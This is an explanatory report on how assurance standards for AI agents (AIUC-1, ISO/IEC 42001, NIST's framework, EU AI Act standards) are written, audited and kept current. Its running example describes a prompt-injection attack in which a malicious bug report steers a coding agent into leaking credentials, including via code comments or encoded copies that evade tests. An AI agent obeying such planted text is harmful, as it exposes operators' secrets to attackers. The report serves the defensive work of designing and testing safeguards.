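# Keeping assurance standards for AI agents up to date

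## What is an assurance standard for AI agents, and what makes it a living document?

An assurance standard for AI agents sets out what an agent and the organisation that runs it must do, and how an outsider can check that they do it. The term "assurance" comes from auditing and means evidence, checked by someone other than the maker, that a system meets stated requirements. Companies that buy agents use these standards to judge vendors whose systems they cannot inspect, and insurers are interested in them as a sign of which agents they can afford to cover. The standards are new. AIUC-1, which covers only AI agents, dates from 2025. Its author, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that also sells insurance for agents. Agents and the attacks on them change within months, so whoever writes such a standard must also decide how to keep it current.

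### The agent and its surroundings

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and then take consequential actions with limited or no human oversight. (Three of its authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC, which matters wherever the paper compares AIUC-1 with its rivals.) An agent is built around a language model. The model can call tools, which are programs such as a web browser or a command line, and permissions limit what those tools may touch. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, an agent usually gets a goal, splits it into subtasks, calls tools, looks at the results and adjusts, typically through hundreds of cycles before a person sees any output. Its actions depend on the context, the available tools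 and what other systems send back.

Nobody can therefore judge an agent's risk from its model alone. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems that share a model can fail in radically different ways because they have different guardrails and prompts and are used in different places. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, therefore has testers examine the assembled system, following the actual connections between its parts.

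A coding agent may be allowed to read a repository (the store of a project's source code and its history), run code and propose changes. The coding-agent company Lovable and AIUC wrote in *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026) that a coding agent produces things that execute, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. How much harm the agent can do depends on how its operator sets it up. One rule of thumb that Trout and colleagues cite, the "rule of two", allows an agent at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to access non-public data, and to communicate externally or make material changes internally. If the project is public, the coding agent has all three: it reads bug reports written by strangers, it can see any passwords stored on the machine, and it can send them anywhere because it runs code. The operator can close that route of attack without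 changing the model, by cutting the network connection and requiring a person to accept the agent's changes before they take effect.

The three permissions in the example also call for different levels of scrutiny. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on a user's behalf, argues that certification should become stricter as an agent moves from processing information to taking actions, and stricter still when an action is irreversible or could harm third parties. On that view, an agent that only reads the repository needs less scrutiny than one that runs code, and an agent that could put its own changes into production would need the most.

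### From requirement to certificate

A requirement is a statement in a standard of what an operator must do or achieve. A control is the specific measure the operator uses to meet it. "Safeguard" is a broader term for any technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk. Someone then tests whether the control works, an auditor writes a report on the evidence, and an assessor issues a certificate, which is a formal statement that a named system met a named version of the standard. The table shows these steps for one requirement, using AIUC-1's division of labour.

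| Step | On the coding agent | Who does it under AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Text in the repository must not lead the agent to disclose credentials | AIUC writes it |
| Control | The agent runs in an isolated environment that holds no passwords and has no network access | The vendor builds and runs it |
| Test | A tester plants malicious bug reports and counts how often a dummy password gets out | AIUC |
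| Report | An auditor examines the configuration, the logs and the test results | An audit firm that the vendor chooses |
| Certificate | A statement that this agent, with these tools and this model, met this version | AIUC |

Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. It says AIUC first looks for gaps, helps the vendor close them and runs adversarial tests on the agent, and then the auditor evaluates the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

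Auditors are themselves checked through accreditation, which is formal recognition that an assessor is competent. AIUC accredits its own auditors, while outside bodies accredit auditors for the older international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The British certifier BSI, which offers AIUC-1 audits, lists three bodies that have accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001 on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser objects that one company writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on badly certified agents.

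A vague requirement at the start weakens the whole chain. For example, "The agent resists malicious instructions" is too vague to test. In *AI-GRACE*, an assurance requirement states the claim, the test method, the pass criterion, the population and workload, the version, and how the assessor treats uncertainty. The pass criterion needs care because a good average can hide a few unacceptable errors. A coding agent that withstands 99% of a thousand planted bug reports has still given up the password ten times.

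Some requirements concern what happened over a period, so a test beforehand can't show whether they were met. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "Our agent is safe" and "a person approves every change the coding agent makes" both leave out details this definition requires. An auditable version of the second claim could be "Under version 3 of the review policy, every change by the agent that entered the main code in March had a signed-in maintainer's prior approval for exactly that change." The records would be the list of approvals and the hosting service's own list of accepted changes, which the agent does not write.

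Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim. The claim is contradicted if even one change was accepted without approval, provided that the list of approvals is complete. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every change in scope and that each change conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Even complete records don't show whether the maintainer understood what they approved.

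### Three kinds of document

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a certificate of this kind is evidence of how an organisation governs its systems, but checking whether a particular system keeps to its mandate requires a separate engagement. An accredited body first reviews the organisation's documents and then how its management system works in practice, and the certificate is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

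The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance that helps organisations find and reduce risks. It does not lead directly to a certificate.

AIUC-1 applies to a specific deployment of an agent. It has 51 requirements under six principles, according to Lovable (2026). Lovable announced in July 2026 that it was the first coding-agent platform to earn the AIUC-1 certificate.

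A software firm could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, have a sound procedure for approving new tools, and still run a coding agent that leaks passwords. An AIUC-1 certificate for that agent is no evidence about the next agent the firm installs. The AIUC-1 certificate may not even cover the agent a customer uses, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and the vendor picks what to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to check for both certificates.

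### What "living" means

NIST describes its framework as "intended to be a living document". On the web page for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it commits to reviewing the content regularly to decide whether an update is appropriate, and a revised version is now in progress. Almost any document changes eventually, so the label is useful only if it has a stricter meaning. A living standard is one with a stated procedure for revision, so that readers can find out in advance who may propose a change, what prompts one, how often new versions appear, and how long the old version remains acceptable alongside the new one (the transition period). A standard can meet this definition whether it is revised every quarter, as AIUC does with AIUC-1, or goes years between versions, as ISO standards do.

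"Updating the standard" can refer to three jobs. Revising the text changes what operators must do, and everyone with a certificate eventually has to meet the new requirements. Refreshing the tests changes the attacks and tasks that testers use, but not the requirements. Reassessing a certified system means checking whether the agent still passes, even if neither the text nor the tests have changed. An assessor does this because time has passed or because the vendor has made a material change, which is one large enough to require a new assessment.

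For the coding agent, the requirement, the tests and the evidence can easily go out of date at different times. The requirement that repository text must not lead the agent to disclose credentials could stay the same for years, but the planted bug reports will need replacing as vendors learn to block the old ones. If the vendor switches to a new model in June, the requirement and the tests may both still be sound, while all the evidence concerns an agent that is no longer running. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying each certificate to one exact combination of code, model version and ontology (the formal description of a business domain that its tests draw on), so that a change to any of them voids the certificate. The accompanying pilot study did not test this design requirement.

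Trout and colleagues recommend a schedule that covers all three jobs. Testers rerun the technical tests with the latest methods about every quarter, auditors review the full set of controls once a year, and the standard's authors revise the text about every quarter. The quarterly retest combines a refreshed test with a reassessment, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the coding agent does worse in September than in June, the agent may have deteriorated or the attacks may have improved. Running June's attacks again alongside the new ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

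Confusing these jobs causes problems. A committee that revises the standard's text for every new attack will never finish, even though adding new tests would have been enough. An operator who cites the latest version of the standard hasn't shown that an agent last audited a year ago meets it.

### What changes under a standard

A requirement can become too weak as agents become more capable. NIST, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026), noted that agents can now work autonomously for hours and can write and debug code. A standard might require a person to review each change a coding agent proposes. That review provides meaningful assurance when the agent proposes twenty lines at a time. If the agent works through the night and presents several thousand lines in the morning, the reviewer can still click "approve" and the operator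 still complies, but the review provides much less assurance.

Attacks change too. At a security conference in August 2026, the firm Novee showed that one malicious bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. All three vendors have released mitigations. A requirement to screen what the user types would not have helped, because the attacker put the malicious text in a bug report that the agent would read.

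Better safeguards can make an old requirement pointless. Many defences against planted instructions try to recognise them, and an inventive enough attacker can get past. Trout and colleagues contrast these defences with designs such as CaMeL, which separates the data an agent reads from the control flow that determines its actions, and so gives a deterministic guarantee. If a coding agent has such a design, requiring it to also pass every file through a recognition filter adds overhead without adding protection against the attacks the design already excludes.

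Whether anyone can check a requirement depends on how the agent is deployed. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025, describes how coding agents first ran on the developer's own machine, then spread to the cloud, and by the end of the year divided long jobs among several sub-agents. Suppose a standard requires a log of every command the agent runs on the developer's machine. Once the work moves to the cloud, that log is empty, and the auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent behaved well. In Zhao's terms, the claim has become undecidable, even though the operator did nothing wrong.

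### Obsolescence and instability

If a standard doesn't change while all this happens, people keep issuing certificates under it and relying on them. This harms the buyer who installs a coding agent because of a certificate whose tests predate the attacks now in use. The harm grows when others build on the standard. Trout and colleagues warn that a legislature could lock a slow-moving standard into law, and that compliance might then have no connection with risk.

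One drawback of frequent revision is instability. Trout and colleagues credit AIUC-1 with concrete guidance but concede that it is "something of a moving target". A vendor that spent two months on an audit in spring may find in summer that the controls it built no longer suffice. Auditors have to learn each version before they can apply it. A buyer comparing a coding agent certified in January with one certified in October may have to read two versions of the standard to find out whether the certificates attest to the same thing.

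## How far do standards fall behind AI agents, and where is the time lost?

Legal scholars call the gap between a technology and the rules for it the "pacing problem". Marchant, Allenby and Herkert used the phrase in the subtitle of their 2011 edited book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The complaint is that some technologies are speeding up while the institutions that oversee them are slowing down. For an assurance standard, the gap can be defined as the time from the first appearance of a risk until the last certificate granted without a check for that risk expires. Rewriting the standard takes up only part of that time, sometimes a small part.

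### Six stages of lag

Suppose attackers learn to steer coding agents by planting bug reports, and the standard for such agents has no requirement that covers this. Before the standard can be updated, somebody has to notice the attack. No procedure sets how long this stage takes, and an attacker may use a trick for months before a researcher publishes it.

Experts then have to agree on a remedy, which can take longer than any committee procedure. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said at a conference in May 2026 that the standards community had barely worked out what assurance and measurement look like for older, predictive systems (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Faster voting doesn't shorten this stage, because experts have to devise a test before a committee can vote on it.

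Drafting and voting come third. ISO, the international standards body, says on its website that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. National members get twelve weeks to vote on the draft and eight on the final text. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards, allow the same periods for their public enquiry and formal vote. Voting therefore takes twenty of roughly 156 weeks, and most of the rest is spent writing, commenting and answering comments.

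A finished standard has no effect until someone adopts it. A certifier has to train its auditors, and a regulator may want to examine the standard before giving it legal force. ISO asks its committees to review each published standard at least every five years. A committee can start sooner, but if it waits for the scheduled review, years may pass before anyone starts drafting a response to a new risk.

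The last two stages, the transition period and the remaining life of old certificates, are easy to confuse. During the transition, vendors can still get certificates under the old version. If a standard with three-year certificates, like those for ISO/IEC 42001, allowed a one-year transition and let every certificate run its full term, buyers could encounter old certificates for four years after the new version was published. If the standard's owner cancelled all old certificates when the transition ended, that would fall to one year. The three years saved are about as long as ISO usually takes from first proposal to publication.

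AIUC writes its standard alone and revises it every quarter, so it avoids most of the committee stage. But if audits are annual, as Trout and colleagues recommend, an agent that passes the day before a revision can go another twelve months before anyone checks it against the new text. In the worst case, about fifteen months pass between AIUC deciding on a requirement and an auditor checking the agent against it, with three spent waiting for the revision and twelve waiting for the audit. The quarterly retests that Trout and colleagues also recommend would show sooner whether the agent is vulnerable to a new attack, if the testers have added that attack to their tests.

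### What a month of lag amounts to

If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L/d*) over a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of four months, a lag of three months means growth by a factor of about 1.7, a year by 8 and three years by 512.

Estimates of *d* for AI agents come mostly from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the time a task takes a person. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take more than an hour or far less.

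In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon of AI agents has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's stricter horizon, which requires success 80% of the time. The longer a standard's lag, the more the choice of doubling time changes the estimate of how far the standard has fallen behind.

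| Lag | Growth if *d* is 196 days | Growth if *d* is 4 months | Growth if *d* is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 3 years | 48 times | 512 times | about 5,100 times |

The three estimates nearly agree for a standard revised quarterly, but they differ by a factor of a hundred for one on ISO's usual schedule, so the figure of 512 is an illustration, not a forecast. It isn't absurd as a description of recent growth, though. METR's figures rose at least 270-fold in three years, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

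The "at least" is needed because METR's task set has too few long tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of the longest tasks, or lies beyond them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. METR had also corrected its modelling assumptions in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. This correction has a small effect on the lag, because with a four-month doubling time, a 20% error in the time horizon is equivalent to less than six weeks. An error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds, as the bottom row of the table shows.

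None of these factors measures how much risk has grown. A horizon is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, so an operator who needs reliable work has to assign much shorter tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which many real jobs lack. More importantly, an agent can do harm quickly. A coding agent that obeys instructions in a planted bug report can leak a password in seconds, so even an agent with a ten-minute horizon can do it. A better model might even be harder to fool, and a very capable agent can't leak passwords this way if it has no passwords or network access.

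Growth in the horizon directly makes requirements that assume short tasks harder to apply, such as the rule that a person must review every change, but a rule that the agent must not hold production passwords hardly depends on the horizon. Multiplying a standard's age by METR's trend is therefore a poor measure of how outdated the standard is as a whole. It is more useful to ask which requirements would fail if tasks became eight times longer.

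### The European standards

The best-documented lag is in the standards for the European Union's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples. An agent that screens job applicants could face these duties, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not.

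The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a provider follows one of these standards, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether its substance matches the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

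European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. The early start may have helped less than it seems, because the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024. For the first fourteen months, the drafters were writing standards for a law whose text wasn't settled.

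Companies meanwhile had to prepare from drafts. In March 2025, a month before the first deadline, *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reported on interviews with 23 European organisations about the unfinished standards. The organisations included the AI company Mistral and the defence company Helsing.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would also skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, the Commission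 was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

One standard, EN 18286, has gone through enquiry, approval and citation. It sets out a quality management system, the procedures by which a provider controls how it develops and maintains its AI systems. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and its later entry, *Artificial intelligence*, give the dates of enquiry and approval, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of citation.

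| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission requests the standards | May 2023 | |
| The draft of EN 18286 enters public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 29 |
| Formal approval closes | 11 June 2026 | 7 |
| The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 4 |
| The first high-risk duties apply | 2 December 2027 | 14 |

The process took 41 months from request to citation, including 29 months before the public saw a formal draft for enquiry. Skipping an eight-week vote could have saved little of that time. The small drafting group is the more promising of the two measures because it addresses the stage that took most of the time.

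Work on EN 18286 did speed up near the end. When the standard entered enquiry, the catalogue listed a forecast publication date of 31 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, about six months early. The dates don't show how much of this was due to the October package.

The other standards remain unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists the drafts under development in July 2026, which cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the quality of datasets. On 21 October, three weeks into the quarter that CEN and CENELEC had set as their target, European Parliament Research still listed one harmonised standard as published and the rest as in development. This order is awkward for agents because the finished standard covers how a company organises its work, whereas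 the drafts on logging, oversight and cybersecurity concern what an agent can do and whether anyone can later reconstruct what it did.

### How the delay reached the law

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but no standards for them were in place. Legislators postponed the duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dates from 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

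In the recitals, legislators give late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with late guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. CEN and CENELEC are therefore not responsible for the full sixteen months by which the first group was postponed.

A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new duties apply may keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hiring agent that reached the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the new duties for years if its vendor left the design unchanged. Few vendors of agents do this, however, so the exemption may be shorter in practice than on paper.

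The Omnibus also adds to the standards waiting to be written. The Commission is to request joint standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two sets. These are to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, but for most subjects it hasn't cited any yet.

### Attempts to shorten the process

NIST has tried to speed up drafting by starting before the committee does. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which it announced in 2025, NIST collects input from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The body then follows its normal procedure and may change any of the text. This gives people who can't sit on a committee for three years a chance to comment.

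In 2025 NIST published its first products, which were outlines for two standards, one on testing and evaluating AI systems and the other on documenting datasets and models. Both subjects matter for agents, since a certificate depends on tests and on knowing which model the assessor tested. But an outline comes even before a zero draft, which comes before the committee's own work. The pilot can save time only if the committee accepts most of what NIST gives it. If members reopen every paragraph, NIST will have added a stage. The European dates give some reason to think the pilot targets the right stage, because 29 of the 41 months went there.

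Another way to save time is to use a document with less legal force. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, which agents run on. It points providers to a code of practice instead. The code is already available, but following it doesn't give providers a presumption of conformity, so they carry more of the risk that an authority will disagree with their reading of the law.

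### What slowness is good for

Committees spend some of their time finding mistakes. A requirement that sounds sensible to a security researcher may be impossible for a small vendor to meet, or may force everyone to buy one company's product. Public enquiry gives the people affected a chance to object before the requirement binds them. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the European committee made roughly this point about the October 2025 package, warning that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

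Their worry has a concrete basis, because the package allows CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard with unresolved comments and begin on the next version immediately. A company that built its procedures around the first version would know that a second was coming, but not which parts of the first would survive. This is the instability that frequent revision brings, caused here by publishing the text too early.

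Standards bodies also have a reason to wait until people understand the technology. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma: a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time they find out. A committee writing detailed rules for agents in May 2023 would have been guessing, because agents with a horizon of a few minutes gave little idea of how people would supervise a system that works overnight.

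How much weight this deserves depends on how the committee uses the time. The published dates don't show how much of the twenty-nine months of drafting went to careful argument and how much to waiting for the next meeting. Outsiders have had trouble finding out, and slow consensus is harder to defend when people can't see who agreed to what. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned a request for information about, among other things, the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has since asked the Commission for more transparency in the process.

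A better argument for patience is that much of what a standard for agents needs is old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. This is still the reason for keeping passwords and network access away from a coding agent that has to read strangers' bug reports. The limit works whether the agent can run for ten minutes or ten days, and it also blocks attacks that nobody has thought of yet, if they need the missing access. Logging requirements also change slowly, because an investigator will want to know what the agent did, under whose authority and with which tools, however good the model becomes. The location of the log may have to change, as it did when coding agents moved from the developer's machine to the cloud.

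In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses divides the problems that new technology causes for law into four kinds: a need for new rules, uncertainty about how old rules apply, old rules that cover too much or too little, and old rules that no longer serve a purpose. Only the first clearly calls for a new requirement. For example, if an auditor is unsure whether "user input" includes a bug report, the standard's owner can publish an interpretation within days, without a vote to change the text.

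Even with such shortcuts, standards need to be updated quickly where attackers keep changing their methods. A requirement to keep the coding agent off the network could still be mostly valid after ISO's three-year process, but the planted bug reports that testers use to check the agent's defences would be useless long before then.

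## Should a requirement name a safeguard or state the purpose it serves?

How quickly a requirement goes out of date depends largely on its wording. A specific requirement names the safeguard, setting or test the operator must use, such as "the agent has no network access". A purpose-level requirement states the result and leaves the means open, such as "planted bug reports must not make the agent leak passwords". These two examples address the same danger, but an auditor checks them differently and they go out of date for different reasons. Regulators of buildings and aircraft have tried the purpose-level approach, and the payment card industry has combined the two.

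### One requirement at three levels

Suppose a standard has to keep credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems) from leaking through the coding agent. The standard could state this requirement at any of three levels.

| | Named safeguard | Measured result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The agent has no network access, and its credentials expire within 15 minutes | In a test with 1,000 planted bug reports, no dummy credential leaves the agent's environment | Outsiders cannot use the agent to obtain the operator's credentials |
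| What the auditor checks | Network settings and expiry times | The test results, the choice of attacks and the definition of a leak | The vendor's argument and the evidence for it |
| How a firm could comply without being safe | The agent puts a credential into a change that the project then publishes | The vendor blocks the attacks in the test and few others | The vendor persuades a lenient auditor |
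| What makes the wording obsolete | A new way of working, such as agents that must download software to do their job | New attacks that the test lacks | Harm that doesn't involve obtaining a credential |

Named safeguards are the easiest to check. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim guidance on agents, which calls for short-lived credentials and blocking network access by default, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. An auditor can verify both by inspecting the configuration. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework in which each of an agent's tools runs in its own sandbox, a closed environment with explicit access rules. These rules must be specified in machine-readable form, so software could do much of the auditor's checking.

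But credentials can escape by a route whoever wrote the requirement didn't think of. A coding agent proposes changes, and in a public project anyone can read them. If a malicious bug report persuades the agent to paste a token into a code comment, the token gets out even though the agent has no network access. An attacker watching the project then has up to 15 minutes to use it.

A measured result covers such routes if the testers look for them. Trout and colleagues compare it to checking whether a car's braking distance is below a limit, whereas a named safeguard would only establish that the car has brakes. The test still needs careful definitions, because testers who search the agent's output only for the exact dummy password will miss a copy that the agent has encoded or split in two. Khan and colleagues give a similar example from fairness testing, where two vendors can both call their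 models fair because they use different measures.

Passing the test also proves less than it seems to. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of completing 1,000 attempts without a leak. A clean result therefore gives roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but a rate just under that would still mean about 30 leaks per 10,000 hostile bug reports. Even this confidence assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test, and real attackers look for weaknesses the test didn't cover.

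A requirement that states its purpose lasts longest, but it can become obsolete too. For example, an agent signed in to a company's cloud account could delete a database on an attacker's instructions. The agent would still meet a requirement to keep credentials from attackers, because the attacker would never obtain one. Widening the purpose to "outsiders cannot act with the operator's authority through the agent" would cover this attack. More general wording covers more cases but gives the auditor fewer specifics to check.

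### When detail is worth its cost

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner set out the economics of this choice in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). People know what a precise rule requires, so they obey it more readily and spend less on disputes. But lawmakers have to gather information and agree on the details to write one, and it usually covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct. Precise rules also go out of date faster, because any change in the circumstances they mention can make them wrong, while the meaning of a word like "reasonable" can change without an amendment.

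In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a "standard" requires afterwards. (Here "standard" means a loosely worded command, not a document like AIUC-1.) Rules usually cost more to create, but loosely worded commands cost more to interpret and apply each time. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question. By his definition, the measured result in the table is a rule, like the named safeguard, because its authors set the pass mark in advance. Only the purpose leaves the decisive judgement to the auditor.

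The argument can take the form of an inequality. Let *F* be the extra cost of working out the details in advance, and *s* the saving each time a vendor or auditor applies the detailed version. Let *h* be the extra harm to expect per use because the fixed details fit the case worse than an assessor's judgement would. If people use the requirement *n* times before it becomes obsolete, detail pays when

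*n* × (*s* − *h*) > *F*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the details cost $100,000 to work out and save $2,000 per use. If they fit every case well, so that *h* is zero, the requirement needs 50 uses before it becomes obsolete to break even. That means 200 uses a year if it lasts three months, or five a year if it lasts ten years. If the details fit badly enough to cause $1,500 of extra harm per use, the requirement needs 200 uses to break even. If the harm exceeds $2,000 per use, the details are never worthwhile, and wider adoption increases the loss.

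Most coding agents do the same kind of work, so the same question about credentials comes up in nearly every audit. This favours a detailed requirement, which saves effort each time the question recurs. The number of audits is still small, but the requirement also saves effort for vendors that build to it without seeking a certificate.

Some requirements go out of date faster than others. A ban on production passwords could stay useful for many years, whereas a list of phrases that a filter must block might last only months. A standard's owner with limited drafting time should therefore use it on details that will last, and leave the rest to the test sets.

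The assessor's competence is the weakest of the three conditions. To judge whether a purpose has been met, an auditor must understand how an agent could leak a credential and be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and few auditors have had much practice with agents. Under AIUC-1, the vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives lenient auditors a commercial advantage wherever the wording leaves room for judgement. Courts make vague law clearer over time by publishing decisions that guide later cases. Auditors rarely publish their reasoning, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard without anyone noticing. The owner of a standard could partly fix this by publishing anonymised decisions.

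### Checking outputs or checking management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and producing an output, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. Naming a safeguard controls how the firm acts, and requiring a measured result controls its output. Management-based regulation adds another option by requiring the firm to plan, which means identifying its own risks, choosing controls for them and keeping records of whether the controls work. For the coding agent, such a requirement could read "The vendor identifies the ways in which credentials could leak, assigns a control to each, and reviews the list every quarter."

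Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on what the regulator can know. If firms are much alike and the regulator knows the remedy, it can require that remedy. If firms differ but the regulator can easily measure the outcome, it should require a result. Management-based regulation suits cases where firms differ and outcomes are hard to measure. Credential leaks fit this last case fairly well, because an attacker who steals a token has good reason to hide the theft.

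There is some evidence that mandatory planning works. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on about 31,000 US manufacturing plants to study fourteen states that made plants plan how to reduce pollution. Plants under these laws cut their releases of toxic chemicals more than plants elsewhere. But those plants also had to report their releases publicly, so regulators and neighbours could see whether the plans worked. There is no comparable public figure for checking a vendor's plan to prevent leaks, so the auditor may have little to judge besides how well the plan is written.

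### The case for starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They recommend that governments start mostly with high-level principles, closely oversee how developers comply, and build expertise quickly. Requirements should then become more specific as good practice emerges. They also warn against premature detail in voluntary standards, not only in laws.

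Their framework treats each requirement separately, since one regime can contain both loose and precise requirements. Four factors set an upper limit on how detailed a requirement should be. More detail is favoured when people understand the risk well, when it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, when legal certainty matters a lot, and when firms' incentives diverge from the regulator's goal.

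Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. They judge that requirements to report information about models can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Requirements to test models for dangerous abilities should stay abstract, because the methods are immature and each developer knows best how to draw out its own model's abilities. Security controls fall in the middle because they are complex and depend on the details of each system, but experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidance, probably by reusing knowledge from national security. For preventing misuse, Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies specify results, such as a certain level of resistance to attacks, rather than techniques.

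The four questions have different answers for different risks from the coding agent. People understand reasonably well how a planted bug report leads to a leaked password, and removing the password clearly helps. Vendors also have a reason to grant broad access, because it makes the agent more useful. These answers support a specific requirement on credentials. Nobody can yet name a setting that would stop an agent from misjudging what its user wanted over a ten-hour task, so a requirement about that risk should stay general or specify a result.

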